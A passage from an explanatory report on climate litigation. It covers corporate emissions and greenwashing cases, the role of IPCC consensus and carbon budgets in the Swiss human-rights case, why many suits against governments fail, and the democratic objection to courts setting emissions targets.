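Milieudefensie also appealed the 2024 ruling, and the Dutch Supreme Court heard the case on 22 May 2026. Shell again said that lawmakers, not courts, should set limits on companies, according to Insurance Journal's *Shell in Top Dutch Court Fight Over Call to Slash Emissions* (2026). AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reported that Shell also called a binding target ineffective and counter-productive.

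In *Shell tries to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal* (2026), the campaign group Milieudefensie argues that Shell contradicts itself by saying that cutting its sales would endanger energy supplies, but also that other companies would immediately replace them. Both statements could be partly true if replacement were slow or incomplete, but then the order would reduce emissions to some extent. Milieudefensie adds that a French court recently rejected similar arguments from the oil company TotalEnergies, in a case brought by another campaign group, Notre Affaire à Tous. Setzer and Higham's count does not include that ruling.

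Milieudefensie expects an advisory opinion by the end of 2026 and the Dutch judgment in the first half of 2027. Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026) gives the second or third quarter of 2027 as the expected date of the judgment. Milieudefensie will probably have to show that the appeal judges made a legal error in requiring so much agreement among experts. Even if it wins, little time will remain before the 2030 deadline.

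Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has been less willing to intervene. In spring 2026 it dismissed Deutsche Umwelthilfe's claims that BMW and Mercedes-Benz must stop selling new combustion-engine cars after 2030 and limit the emissions of those sold before then. As Setzer and Higham explain, the judges thought legislation already regulated transport emissions extensively, so courts should not forbid what it allowed. They also left parliament to decide whether individual companies should have carbon budgets. Chambers describes these as the first final judgments by a top European civil court on whether private law obliges companies to cut emissions. The Dutch and German courts disagree about whether climate legislation leaves room for a further duty, although neither has imposed a specific figure for emissions cuts.

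### Paying for past emissions

In a claim for damages, the court does not have to decide how much the company must cut its future emissions, but the claimant has to trace a particular loss to the company's past emissions.

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide in the Peruvian Andes, sued the German power company RWE because a growing glacial lake threatened to flood his home. He wanted RWE to pay 0.47 percent of the cost of flood protection, matching its estimated share of historical industrial emissions. In May 2025 an appeal court in Hamm dismissed the claim because it put the chance of a flood reaching his house within thirty years at about 1 percent, which was too low for liability. But the court accepted that a large emitter can in principle be liable for climate risks, even to someone on another continent.

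Claimants have since sued over harm that has already happened. Pakistani farmers are suing RWE and the cement maker Heidelberg Materials over the 2022 floods, and more than 100 Filipinos are suing Shell in London over a 2021 typhoon. These claimants do not have to prove a future risk, but they still have to show what the defendants' emissions contributed to the damage.

In *Smith v. Fonterra*, New Zealand's Supreme Court ruled in February 2024 that a climate case against seven large companies, including the dairy company Fonterra, should go to trial. Michael Smith, a Māori elder, had sued them for negligence and public nuisance, and had asked the courts to recognise a new wrong of damaging the climate. The judges held that his claim was arguable and that they could not safely decide such novel questions before hearing evidence. They did not find any company liable, and the government has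 since announced legislation to shield companies from such claims.

Courts have become more open to hearing these cases. Since 2020, judges have made significant preliminary rulings in 30 cases that sought damages or changes to a company's conduct, and they let half of the cases continue. A ruling that lets a case continue establishes only that the claim might succeed if the claimants can prove the facts.

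### When a climate claim is misleading

A claimant suing over a misleading statement does not have to prove climate damage. Under EU consumer law, it is enough that a business made a commercial statement that was false or likely to deceive the average consumer, and that the statement could influence a decision such as buying a ticket. Consumer and environmental groups can often sue without finding a customer who was deceived.

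FossielVrij, a Dutch campaign group, sued KLM over its "Fly Responsibly" advertising. In March 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found 15 of the 19 statements it examined misleading. Some were too vague, and others exaggerated what alternative fuels and tree planting could achieve. KLM had already stopped using the statements, so the court declared them unlawful without ordering a correction. The airline could keep advertising flights as long as it described their climate impact honestly.

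TotalEnergies told consumers that it aimed to be carbon neutral by 2050 and a major player in the energy transition. In October 2025 the Paris Judicial Court ruled that this was a misleading commercial practice, because the company was still expanding oil and gas production. It ordered TotalEnergies to remove the statements. Setzer and Higham call this the first judgment to hold a major multinational oil company liable for misleading environmental claims. The judges referred to a 2024 EU directive that prohibits claims about future environmental performance unless "clear, objective, publicly available and verifiable commitments and targets" support them.

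The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility, a shareholder group, sued the gas company Santos over its description of its fuels as "clean" and its plan to reach net zero by 2040. Under Australian law, a statement about the future is misleading if the company has no reasonable grounds for it. The Federal Court dismissed the case in early 2026, noting that Santos had addressed informed investors, who would understand that such a plan depends on technology and markets and may change. The court ordered the group to pay all of Santos's legal costs, and the group has appealed.

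The audience largely explains why Santos won and TotalEnergies lost. A motorist who reads a carbon-neutrality claim on an energy company's website is unlikely to study the assumptions behind it, but a professional investor is expected to. The type of statement matters too. A court can use evidence to check a claim about what a fuel or an offset achieves today, but a plan for 2040 may be reasonable when published and still fail.

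### Why judges enforce honesty more readily than cuts

In a misleading-claims case, the judge compares what the company said with what it was doing or could prove, so nobody has to calculate the company's fair share of emissions cuts. In the TotalEnergies case, the judges could compare the company's promise of carbon neutrality with its growing production without deciding how much oil it may produce.

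Scientific disagreement also affects the two types of case differently. Milieudefensie had to establish a standard, and it lost because experts disagreed about the right path for oil and gas. A company that advertises its strategy as "in line with the Paris Agreement" has to support that claim itself, so the same disagreement makes the claim harder to defend.

The market-substitution argument also fails here, because the harm is the deception. If TotalEnergies removes a misleading statement, the deception ends even if worldwide emissions stay the same. Legislators have already prohibited misleading advertising, so it is hard to accuse a judge who applies that rule to climate claims of taking over climate policy.

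The success rate is therefore higher partly because claimants ask for less. TotalEnergies could comply with the judgment by changing its website while continuing to expand production. The 65 percent figure also combines types of case with different outcomes. American consumers who sued over green claims about particular products have usually lost, and about a third of the closed cases of that type were settled.

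### Does liability discourage pledges?

Some companies have responded by saying less about their climate efforts, a practice known as greenhushing. If a company that publishes a target risks a lawsuit while a silent competitor does not, its lawyers have good reason to recommend silence. Investors and customers then learn less, and the company faces less public pressure to act.

Some evidence suggests that companies retreat when challenged. In 2025 a Brazilian consumer group, IDEC, requested information about a scheme that let passengers of the airline GOL offset their flights. The scheme turned out to have kept selling digital tokens for carbon credits after the body certifying the credits had banned the practice. GOL closed the scheme and deleted the publicity for it. In Australia, the gas company Woodside put less emphasis on alignment with the Paris Agreement after Greenpeace sued it.

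Neither retreat clearly harmed the climate. GOL withdrew a doubtful product, and Woodside toned down a claim that Greenpeace considered misleading. It would be worse if a company abandoned a sound plan for fear of being sued. Setzer and Higham report that some companies have ended sustainability efforts altogether, but they do not establish how often litigation was the reason. They also found that new cases over misleading claims are becoming less frequent. Companies may have become more careful or more silent, or claimants may worry about discouraging climate action.

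A company that withdraws its climate claims, or never makes any, can still be sued. IDEC sued the airline GOL even after GOL had deleted its publicity, and is seeking at least 5 million reais in damages. Milieudefensie could also have sued Shell if Shell had never published a target. EU law was meant to require large companies to adopt climate transition plans, which would have made it harder for them to stay silent, but the EU has since dropped that requirement.

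A pledge can also help the company that makes it, as Shell's target for its own operations did. But a published target can be used against the company. When Shell told the court that it had no control over its customers' emissions, the judges pointed out that it had set targets for reducing them. A company that can explain its target and document its progress takes less of a risk by publishing it than one with only a slogan. One question in the Santos appeal is whether this also holds for a long-term plan that depends heavily on future technology.

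## What scientific consensus does in these cases

In the Shell appeal, the Dutch judges accepted the danger of climate change and a global figure for emissions cuts, but they found too little agreement on what an oil company should contribute.

A claimant therefore needs a standard for establishing the danger, setting an emissions target to address it, and assigning a share of that target to one defendant. Scientists and governments agree almost completely on the danger, less on the target, and very little on how to divide it.

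Because scientists agreed on the danger of climate change, the KlimaSeniorinnen had much less to prove. The European Court of Human Rights normally requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", although strong and consistent inferences can supply it. In their case against Switzerland, the court accepted as fact that human-caused climate change seriously threatens people's rights, that states know this and can act, and that current global efforts will not hold warming to 1.5°C. Neither Switzerland nor any of the eight governments that intervened had challenged the IPCC findings behind these statements.

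A carbon budget depends on choices that scientific evidence cannot settle. The IPCC can estimate how much carbon dioxide the world may still emit only after someone has chosen a temperature limit and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. The world could emit 400 gigatonnes from 2020 onwards for a 67 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C, but only 300 gigatonnes, a quarter less, for an 83 percent chance. Governments agreed on a temperature goal in Paris, but they did not say how certain they wanted to be of meeting it.

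### Why a state can hardly dispute the IPCC

Scientists draft the summary of each IPCC report, then meet with government delegates to go through it line by line until everyone accepts the wording. The scientists check that any changes still match the underlying report. A government that doubts a finding can object at that meeting. If it first raises the doubt in court, it has to explain why its own delegates approved the wording.

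The European Court of Human Rights gave the IPCC's reports "particular importance" because of how the panel selects literature, reviews and approves its reports, and corrects errors. The court also noted that the findings matched the position states had taken in their climate commitments. Switzerland had cited the reports to defend its targets, so it could hardly have disputed them.

Governments approve the summaries by consensus, so any of them can hold out for softer wording, and the result may be too cautious. That caution makes the summaries more useful to a claimant, because even oil exporters accepted the final wording.

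The procedure has less force outside the summaries, because governments accept the long chapters as a balanced account of the research without negotiating the text. The 25 to 40 percent range in *Urgenda* came from a chapter, and it became hard to dispute mainly because governments kept repeating it at climate conferences.

Approving an IPCC report also commits a government only to what the report contains, and the IPCC does not publish national carbon budgets. According to KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz's *Communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2025), the Swiss government cited this to argue that no agreed method existed.

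### Switzerland's share of the carbon budget

The association calculated a Swiss budget by giving everyone in the world an equal share of the emissions remaining from 2020. Switzerland has about 0.11 percent of the world's population. To find out when the budget would run out, the association assumed that Swiss carbon dioxide emissions would fall by 34 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2040, roughly as the government planned.

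| Step | 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Global budget from 2020 | 400 gigatonnes | 300 gigatonnes |
| Swiss share by population (0.11%) | 0.44 gigatonnes | 0.33 gigatonnes |
| Year the Swiss budget runs out | around 2034 | around 2030 |

Using up 0.44 gigatonnes by 2034 means emitting an average of about 30 million tonnes a year. Switzerland does not plan to reach net zero until 2050, so even with the larger budget it would keep emitting for about 16 years after its share ran out.

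Another common rule divides the budget by current emissions. It normally favours rich countries, but it makes little difference to Switzerland. The government put the country's share of world emissions at around 0.1 percent, which would give it about 0.4 gigatonnes, slightly less than its share by population. One reason is that Switzerland imports many goods whose production causes emissions elsewhere. In South Korea, by contrast, switching from population to current emissions made the 1.5°C budget last about seven years longer.

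The result is very different if past emissions and wealth count. The association cited the Climate Action Tracker, a research project that rates national climate policies. The project had found that Switzerland's fair share required a cut of between 160 and more than 200 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. If Switzerland emitted 100 units in 1990, a 160 percent cut would take it to minus 60. Even if it stopped emitting entirely, it would have to remove 60 units a year from the air or pay for cuts of that size in other countries. With the planned domestic cut of 34 percent, it would still emit 66 units, so it would have to remove 126 units a year or pay for equivalent cuts abroad.

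The association prefers a calculation of this kind. It told the court that an equal share per person from 2020 is not fair, because it ignores what countries emitted earlier and what they can afford. KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz adds that the Swiss government also accepts this. Neither side therefore regards the simple calculation in the table as fair. The association used it to show that Swiss policy failed even a lenient test.

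*The trouble with carbon budgets, offsets and removals in climate litigation* (Bluwstein, 2026) concludes that Switzerland's fair-share budget is already negative and that its equal share per person is almost gone. Bluwstein argues that Switzerland therefore cannot meaningfully implement the Strasbourg judgment, because a negative budget would require an "emergency brake" that no state can bear. This is a serious problem if the judgment requires Switzerland to meet a fair-share budget at home. But the court also allowed other ways of quantifying emissions and, as Bluwstein points out, avoided the question of offsets and removals.

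### Why courts do not choose a sharing rule

Scientists can calculate what each rule would give a country but cannot show which rule is just. In a memorandum, the environmental law institute IGSD (2023) found no generally accepted definition of a "fair share" in international environmental law. The studies it reviewed start from different principles, such as equality or responsibility for past emissions. For Switzerland, the results range from 0.44 gigatonnes to less than zero, so a judge's choice of rule would largely decide the case.

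The Swiss government exploited this disagreement by calling the studies subjective and pointing out that the Climate Action Tracker itself acknowledged that there was no agreed framework. The European judges declined to settle the argument.

Leaving the choice to governments also has a drawback, because each can pick the rule that suits it. Suppose the world had only two countries, each producing half of all emissions, with 20 percent of the population in one and 80 percent in the other. The smaller country would divide the carbon budget by current emissions and claim 50 percent, while the larger would divide it by population and claim 80 percent. Both could defend their rule, but their claims would add up to 130 percent of the budget.

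A court could avoid both problems by asking whether a policy fails under every plausible rule. Switzerland's planned emissions exceeded its share by population and its share by current emissions, and they were even further above any share that accounts for history and wealth. The European Court of Human Rights came close to this reasoning when it observed that Switzerland allowed more emissions than "even" an equal share per person would permit. But it relied mainly on gaps in Swiss law and the lack of any budget.

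This approach would still require agreement on the number. The IPCC's 2018 budget for a 67 percent chance of staying below 2°C was 1,170 gigatonnes, and Switzerland's share by population would be about 1.3 gigatonnes. Even if the country kept emitting 30 million tonnes a year until 2050, it would use only about 0.9 gigatonnes, so the same plan would pass. A rule based on the cost of cutting emissions might also help Switzerland, which told the court that its costs were high.

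The governments that supervise the judgment have also avoided the choice. In the Council of Europe's *H46-37 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), they noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". The association KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz objects in its *Statement on the Approach Used by Switzerland* (2025) that the Swiss calculation did not start from a global budget tied to a temperature limit and a probability, and applied no sharing rule. In its *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9*, the association calls the result a projection of what the country intends to emit, not a calculation of what it is entitled to emit.

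The dispute is harder to resolve because "carbon budget" has more than one meaning. A Verfassungsblog article on the judgment explains that it can mean a cap that keeps a country on course for its own target, as in the United Kingdom. The Swiss government produced something close to that, but the association wants a budget based on Switzerland's share of what the whole world may still emit.

### Does a rights claim need scientific agreement?

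Climate claimants can usually rely on scientific agreement about the danger. Such agreement is often missing for other hazards, including frontier AI, where experts still disagree about how serious the danger is.

Claimants in this position often invoke the precautionary principle. Under the UNFCCC's version, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The Swiss government replied that the principle was controversial as a rule of international law, that it was too vague to guide decisions, and that the European Court had relied on it only in the rather specific context of *Tătar v. Romania*.

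That case arose after a dam at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare failed in January 2000 and released water containing cyanide. A father and son who lived nearby complained, partly because the son's asthma had worsened. In 2009 the European Court held that they had not proved that cyanide was the cause. It still found a violation of Article 8, because the authorities had not properly assessed a serious risk or kept residents adequately informed. The KlimaSeniorinnen judges later drew on *Tătar* when they held that the public must have access to the studies behind climate policy.

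In January 2025 the European Court of Human Rights applied similar reasoning to the right to life in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*. The case concerned the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), a part of the Campania region where people had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste for decades. The court found that Italy had violated Article 2 by failing to respond in a systematic and coordinated way. Italy still had a duty to protect people when the precise effects on a particular applicant's health were uncertain. Heri (2025) calls this a "risk-based approach to causality". According to Blackstone Chambers, the court relied on a precautionary approach, so the Swiss government could no longer describe *Tătar* as an isolated case.

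Some of the Italian applicants nevertheless lost because the European Court of Human Rights found too little evidence that they or their relatives had lived in the polluted areas. The court required less proof of how pollution affects the body, but it still required proof of exposure.

Other claims have failed entirely because of uncertainty. In *Asselbourg v. Luxembourg* (1999), the court rejected a complaint from people who feared pollution from a steelworks. It held that someone who complains of a future violation must produce "reasonable and convincing evidence" that it is likely to affect them personally, and that suspicion or conjecture is not enough. In *Luginbühl v. Switzerland* (2006), it rejected a complaint about a mobile phone mast because scientists had not established that radiation within the legal limits was harmful. In *Ivan Atanasov v. Bulgaria* (2010), a man who lived near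 a mining waste pond lost because he could not show that the pollution had affected him enough. The court has since cited that case for the rule that a breach of environmental standards does not by itself prove a breach of someone's rights.

These decisions are compatible with *Tătar* and *Cannavacciuolo* because the uncertainty was of a different kind. Nobody in those two cases doubted that cyanide or burning toxic waste could make people ill, only how much harm they had done to a particular person. With the mobile phone mast, the doubt was about whether there was any danger at all. A rights claim therefore does not require scientific consensus, but it does require some evidence of a serious risk. The KlimaSeniorinnen judges said that the risk must meet "a certain threshold", without specifying how much scientific support that takes. The two successful cases also involved unusually visible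 local hazards, so they offer less help to someone who relies on a disputed forecast.

### What disagreement allows a court to order

In *Cannavacciuolo* the court gave Italy until 30 April 2027, two years after the judgment became final, to adopt a comprehensive strategy, an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform. It did not set a maximum level of pollution. The court issued these instructions in a "pilot judgment", a procedure for problems that affect many people in the same way. Lacal (2026) notes that the court had never used this procedure in an environmental case.

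Uncertainty is a good reason to order measures like these. Monitoring is most useful when nobody knows how far the pollution has spread, and publishing the results lets residents protect themselves in the meantime. If the danger turns out to be smaller than feared, the state has lost some money and time. By contrast, a wrong emissions figure could force a government to cut more than it needs to, or let it stop cutting too early.

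The precautionary principle therefore helps a claimant who wants an investigation much more than one who wants a figure. It can support an 83 percent chance of staying below 1.5°C over a 67 percent chance, but the same reasoning would support 90 percent. It also gives no guidance on which country should make the additional cuts. It did not help Milieudefensie in its case against Shell, where only the standard was in doubt.

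Courts that ordered a specific emissions cut had more agreement to rely on. The Dutch judges in *Urgenda* had a range of cuts that governments had endorsed, and the Belgian figure matched an EU target. A political decision can therefore provide a number that science alone does not. The German and South Korean judges had no agreed national share and ordered only better planning.

To order a defendant to meet a specific figure, then, a court needs at least an agreed minimum that it can apply to that defendant, whether it comes from scientists, governments or a statute. But credible evidence of a serious risk and an inadequate official response can be enough for an order to investigate the danger, inform the public or adopt a plan.

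## Why many climate suits against governments fail

Most suits against a government's whole climate policy fail, often before a judge considers the science. Of the 49 or more of these suits, called framework cases, that have reached a country's highest court, 18 favoured climate action (37 percent) and 31 did not. Claimants do better with narrower suits. Setzer and Higham count 215 climate cases of all kinds against governments in the highest courts since 2015, and more than half favoured climate action. If that total includes the framework cases, at least 90 of the other 166 (54 percent) succeeded.

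### What the count includes

In *Global trends in climate change litigation*, Setzer and Higham (2026) count any outcome from a highest court, including a ruling on whether a case may go to trial or a refusal to hear an appeal. In most federal countries, a state's supreme court can count as a highest court, and a framework case can challenge the policy of a state or region. The 31 defeats therefore include both cases in which judges found a climate policy lawful and cases in which no judge examined the policy. Setzer and Higham do not say how many defeats were of each kind, or whether they count rulings by the European Union's court and the European Court of Human Rights.

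The 18 successes are also a mixed group. The survey's examples include *Leghari*, decided by a provincial court in Pakistan, and *Finch v. Surrey County Council*, a British challenge to a single oil project. Without those two, the success rate would hardly change, at 16 out of 47, or 34 percent. A success can also be partial, as in *Neubauer*, and a defeat can help later claimants. Setzer and Higham class the children's complaint to the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child as unfavourable but accept that it clarified several points of international law.

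The count leaves out more than 110 framework cases that have not reached a highest court, including the Belgian *Klimaatzaak*, which is still under appeal, and the two British cases that the government lost in the High Court. If a government accepts defeat in a lower court, or a claimant loses there and cannot afford to appeal, the case never enters the count. The 37 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of a new claim's chances.

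Success depends heavily on the country. German claimants have brought many cases to the highest courts but won relatively few, while claimants in South and Southeast Asia have won a very high proportion of theirs. Setzer and Higham attribute the Asian results largely to constitutional rights to a healthy environment.

### Harm that everyone shares

In May 2018, 36 people from farming and tourism families in five EU countries, Kenya and Fiji sued the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments. Sáminuorra, an association of young Indigenous Sámi in Sweden, joined them. They challenged three laws designed to cut EU emissions by 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, and wanted a cut of at least 50 to 60 percent.

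Under the EU treaties, a private person can challenge legislation only if it is of "direct and individual concern" to them. The EU's Court of Justice decided in *Plaumann* (1963) that a measure concerns someone individually only if it singles them out from everyone else, much as if it were addressed to them. The families argued that they met this test because climate change harmed each of them differently, some through drought and others through floods, heatwaves or melting snow.

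In *Carvalho and Others v Parliament and Council* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this argument, holding that a law does not single people out just because they suffer differently from others. It also held that claimants cannot avoid the test by invoking a fundamental right, because general legislation nearly always affects somebody's rights and everyone would then be able to sue. The association Sáminuorra lost because it could sue on behalf of its members only if they could sue themselves. The families had also sought compensation in the form of an order for steeper emissions cuts, but the court treated this as the same claim as their challenge to the legislation.

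The strongest objection to the *Carvalho* judgment is that it gives people less protection the more widespread the harm is, which the families called paradoxical. *The End of Plaumann in Climate Litigation* adds that the treaty mentions only "individual concern", and that the court itself added the requirement to be singled out. The judges said they could not set aside a condition laid down in the treaty, but that reasoning is circular if the court added the strict part of the condition. In 2002 Advocate General Jacobs, an adviser to the court, proposed that a substantial adverse effect on a person's interests should be enough. The court refused to change the test then, and more recently, in a tobacco case, it declined another adviser's suggestion to apply the test more flexibly.

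The court's worry about letting everyone sue is understandable, since under Jacobs's test any farmer who lost a harvest might challenge any EU climate law. But it could have limited claims in other ways. The families proposed admitting only claims of serious interference with a personal right, and the European Court of Human Rights later limited such claims mainly to associations. The EU's lower court had also told the families that they could get the laws reviewed through a national court, which can refer a question about EU law to the Court of Justice. They answered that they would need to sue in every member state to change an EU-wide limit.

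The *Neubauer* order is dated one day before the *Carvalho* judgment. The claimants in the two cases had similar grievances, but German law did not require the *Neubauer* complainants to be singled out, so the rule on standing explains most of the difference in outcome. The EU later adopted a 2030 emissions-reduction target of 55 percent, within the range the *Carvalho* families had wanted.

Damien Carême's complaint against France failed because he had moved away, which a town acting as claimant cannot do. He was mayor of Grande-Synthe when the town began its successful case against the French government, and he also complained to the European Court of Human Rights in his own name. By then he had been elected to the European Parliament and had moved to Brussels. According to the court's *Grand Chamber Decision Careme v. France inadmissible* (2024), he could no longer claim to be a victim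 as a citizen or former resident of the town. The decision is hard to fault, since a flood in Grande-Synthe would no longer threaten his home.

### Harm across a border

The European Court of Human Rights rejected Carême's complaint on 9 April 2024, the day it decided the Swiss case. It also rejected *Duarte Agostinho*, in which residents of Portugal sought to hold Portugal and 32 other states responsible for emissions that harmed them at home.

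Under Article 1 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a state owes Convention rights to people within its jurisdiction, which usually means its own territory. The European Court of Human Rights (2024) described two main exceptions. A state has jurisdiction abroad if it controls an area there, usually through military action, or if its agents control a person, for example by detaining them. A state does not gain jurisdiction over someone abroad merely because a decision it makes at home affects them. The court applied that rule in 2020 to people who requested Belgian visas from outside Belgium.

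The court rejected the Portuguese residents' argument that climate change was exceptional enough to justify extending these rules. According to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Extraterritorial Human Rights and Climate Change at the ECtHR*, it said their approach would create an "untenable level of uncertainty" for states and turn the Convention into a "global climate change treaty". CRIN's *Duarte Agostinho and Others v Portugal and 32 Others* explains that EU citizenship did not give the residents a sufficient link to the other states either. The complaint against Portugal, the only state left, failed because the residents had not gone to the Portuguese courts first.

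Columbia Law School's *On the Duarte Agostinho Decision* (2024) accepts that the result was consistent with earlier cases but disputes that it was inevitable. The existing tests suit military occupation and arrest, where a state harms people by controlling them or the place they live. A state that burns coal can damage a harvest abroad without controlling anybody. However, a duty to cut emissions requires extensive regulation, and governments normally answer to their own voters for the regulations they make. Few national courts accept claims from people abroad, so the European Court of Human Rights might also have had to hear such cases without an earlier judgment to work from.

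The ruling on jurisdiction leaves a serious gap for people whose own country emits little, because no change in its policy can protect them. The ruling on domestic remedies mainly causes delay, and it has a practical justification. The court noted that without any Portuguese judgments it lacked a clear picture of the applicants' situation. The Swiss association had spent years losing in its national courts, and that record helped it win in Strasbourg.

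### The wrong defendant or the wrong time

After *Neubauer*, young activists filed similar complaints against individual German states. Euronews (2025) reports that the Federal Constitutional Court dismissed all of them in early 2022 because the federal climate act does not make each state responsible for meeting the national targets. These defeats may partly explain Germany's low success rate. A claim depends heavily on whether the defendant itself has the duty. A court has since ordered Baden-Württemberg to do more, but it did so under that state's own climate act.

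Other claims fail because they come too early. In November 2025 the British High Court dismissed a challenge by the campaign group Oceana UK to 32 licences for oil and gas exploration. It held that the government could update its environmental assessments at later stages. The European Court of Human Rights used similar reasoning when it ruled in Norway's favour. Claims can also fail because they come too late, as when the South Korean complainants challenged a target that the government had already abandoned.

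### Harm that a court says it cannot repair

American federal courts hear a case only if a judgment could redress the claimant's injury. In *Juliana v. United States*, young Americans sued the federal government in 2015 over climate harm. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that they lacked standing because the courts could not redress the harm they described.

A lower court let the plaintiffs amend their claim. According to Barry and Tigre's *Climate Litigation Updates (March 2025, Part 2)*, the new version sought a declaration that the national energy system and a law on natural gas imports and exports were unconstitutional. In May 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, rejecting the argument that a more recent Supreme Court decision had made it easier to obtain a declaration. On 24 March 2025 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case,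 which ended it after almost ten years.

Four days earlier, Utah's Supreme Court had rejected a similar case, *Natalie R. v. State of Utah*. The claimants said that state laws and government conduct designed to maximise fossil fuel production violated their rights to life and liberty. They could no longer challenge one of the laws because the legislature had amended it. The other provisions left officials free to decide how much development to allow, so the court thought striking them down would probably not reduce the harm. The claimants also asked the court to say what the constitution required, but the judges said they could not give advisory opinions. They refused to review the government's conduct in general because the claimants had not identified particular permits or decisions.

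The redress rule and the separation of powers objection are closely related, because a court that may not redesign the energy system can easily conclude that it has no useful remedy. But judges worried about their role can declare a violation without setting a target, as the first Belgian court did in *Klimaatzaak* and the European Court of Human Rights did in the Swiss case. American courts answer that a declaration is useless unless it is likely to change something. That condition is fair, but refusing a declaration on that ground assumes that a government would carry on as before after its highest court had found its policy unconstitutional.

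One could also reply that a partial remedy is still a remedy. A federal court in Hawaii reasoned this way in March 2025, in a case the Center for Biological Diversity brought under the Endangered Species Act. The National Marine Fisheries Service had refused to adopt rules protecting threatened corals from climate change, partly because it said such rules would have limited effect. The judge found this explanation inadequate, since "a collection of limited effects" can add up to something more significant, and told the agency to reconsider. The Center had standing because its members had dived on the reefs and planned to return. So an American court can accept the Dutch argument that small contributions matter, at least where the claimant has a statute to rely on and a specific decision to challenge.

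Strict standing rules also block opponents of climate policy. In the same month, a New York appeals court rejected a suit by members of city pension schemes who objected to the sale of the schemes' fossil fuel investments. Their pensions were fixed, so the sale had not injured them. Around 12 percent of the climate cases filed in 2025 aimed to prevent, delay or reverse climate action. If courts let anybody challenge a climate law for being too weak, they will find it harder to turn away people who think it is too strict.

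### Which differences explain the results

The table compares what claimants asked for in some of the main cases. It lists only the argument that decided each case.

| Case | Claimant | Legal basis | What the claimant wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* | Foundation acting for residents | Human rights treaty with domestic force | A minimum cut by 2020 | Won |
| *Friends of the Irish Environment* | Campaign group | Climate act | Quashing of a vague plan | Won |
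| *Neubauer* | Young people and others | Constitutional freedoms | A stricter climate law | Won in part |
| *Carvalho* | Families and an association | EU fundamental rights | A higher EU target | Lost on standing |
| *Duarte Agostinho* | Residents of Portugal | Human rights treaty | Action by 33 states | Lost on jurisdiction and unused remedies |
| *Juliana* | Young people | US Constitution | A declaration about the energy system | Lost on redress |

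The outcome depends less on the type of claimant than on whether the claimant fits the rules of the chosen court. Young people won in Germany but lost in the United States, and associations won in the Netherlands but lost in Luxembourg.

The legal basis of a claim explains much more, and the best evidence comes from cases in which claimants made two arguments. The Irish campaigners had no standing to rely on human rights, but they won on the climate act before the same judges and against the same plan. The *Neubauer* complainants lost their argument about the state's duty to protect them but won the one about their future freedom. Comparing arguments within a case rules out most other explanations, such as politics or the quality of the lawyers.

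The remedy claimants request matters mainly once a court has agreed to hear the case. South Korean judges upheld the 2030 target, which the complainants had challenged, but found the lack of targets after 2030 unconstitutional. Courts give governments wide discretion over how ambitious their targets are, but much less over whether to have a plan. Requesting a more modest remedy doesn't help if the claim fails at an earlier stage, as in *Juliana*, where the claimants reduced their request to a declaration and still lost.

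Some apparent differences between cases also come from judges disagreeing about the role of courts, as the two Belgian courts did over whether they could order an emissions target.

### Should judges set a climate target at all?

A person can accept all of the IPCC's findings and still object to judges setting emissions targets. Faster cuts impose costs on particular people, such as farmers, drivers and tenants with gas boilers. A parliament can compensate them, move the burden to someone else or decide that hospitals need the money more. A court hears only the parties to the case, decides only about emissions and does not have to raise the money. Voters can also replace a parliament that chooses badly, but they cannot vote out a court.

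A judge who picks a percentage for emissions cuts is also deciding what is fair, which people normally do through elections. If the judge bases the percentage on a constitution or a human rights treaty, the next parliament may be unable to reverse it. This objection applies even if the judge's target is better than parliament's, because self-government includes the right to make poor decisions.

Supporters of these cases often argue that children and people abroad bear the consequences but have no vote. The same is true of public debt and school spending, yet few people want courts to set those. Climate change is different mainly because later voters cannot undo the emissions, as the German judges stressed. That is a good reason for courts to examine whether parliament has considered the future, but they cannot derive a specific emissions target from it.

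A stronger reply is that courts are enforcing limits the state has accepted. The record mostly supports this. When claimants won in the highest courts of Germany, South Korea, Ireland, France, Colombia and Brazil, judges enforced existing targets, demanded better plans or ordered the release of money. Even Brazil's deforestation figure came from an earlier government. *Urgenda* is the only case in which a national supreme court upheld a figure that the government had never adopted as its own target, and that figure was lower than a target the government had abandoned.

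This reply works best when parliament wrote the rule and can rewrite it. Irish judges who quash a plan under a climate act are carrying out parliament's instructions. The reply is less convincing in Germany, where the constitution limits how far parliament may weaken its long-term goal. It is weakest when a court derives a specific emissions cut from a human rights treaty, as in the Netherlands, where parliament could not escape the 25 percent figure by passing a law. States that ratified the European Convention on Human Rights accepted a duty to protect life and the home, but getting from that duty to a 25 percent cut takes several contestable steps.

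The democratic objection is therefore strongest against a kind of order that courts very rarely make, and is a much weaker reason for refusing to hear a case at all. The Luxembourg judges could have heard the *Carvalho* families' case and still given the EU's legislators as much discretion over the target as the German and South Korean courts gave their national legislators.

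## What governments did after losing

Germany's parliament tightened its climate law three months after the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against it. The Dutch government took almost four years to announce most of the measures it linked to *Urgenda*. South Korea's parliament appears to have missed its deadline, and Switzerland's government said it had already complied. In all four cases, the judges had let politicians choose the measures.

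### The Netherlands: a target met in a pandemic year

The Dutch State appealed after the first *Urgenda* judgment in June 2015, and for several years it did little more than it had already planned. In March 2019, five months after the State lost its first appeal, the minister for economic affairs and climate sent parliament a letter with measures for reaching the 25 percent cut.

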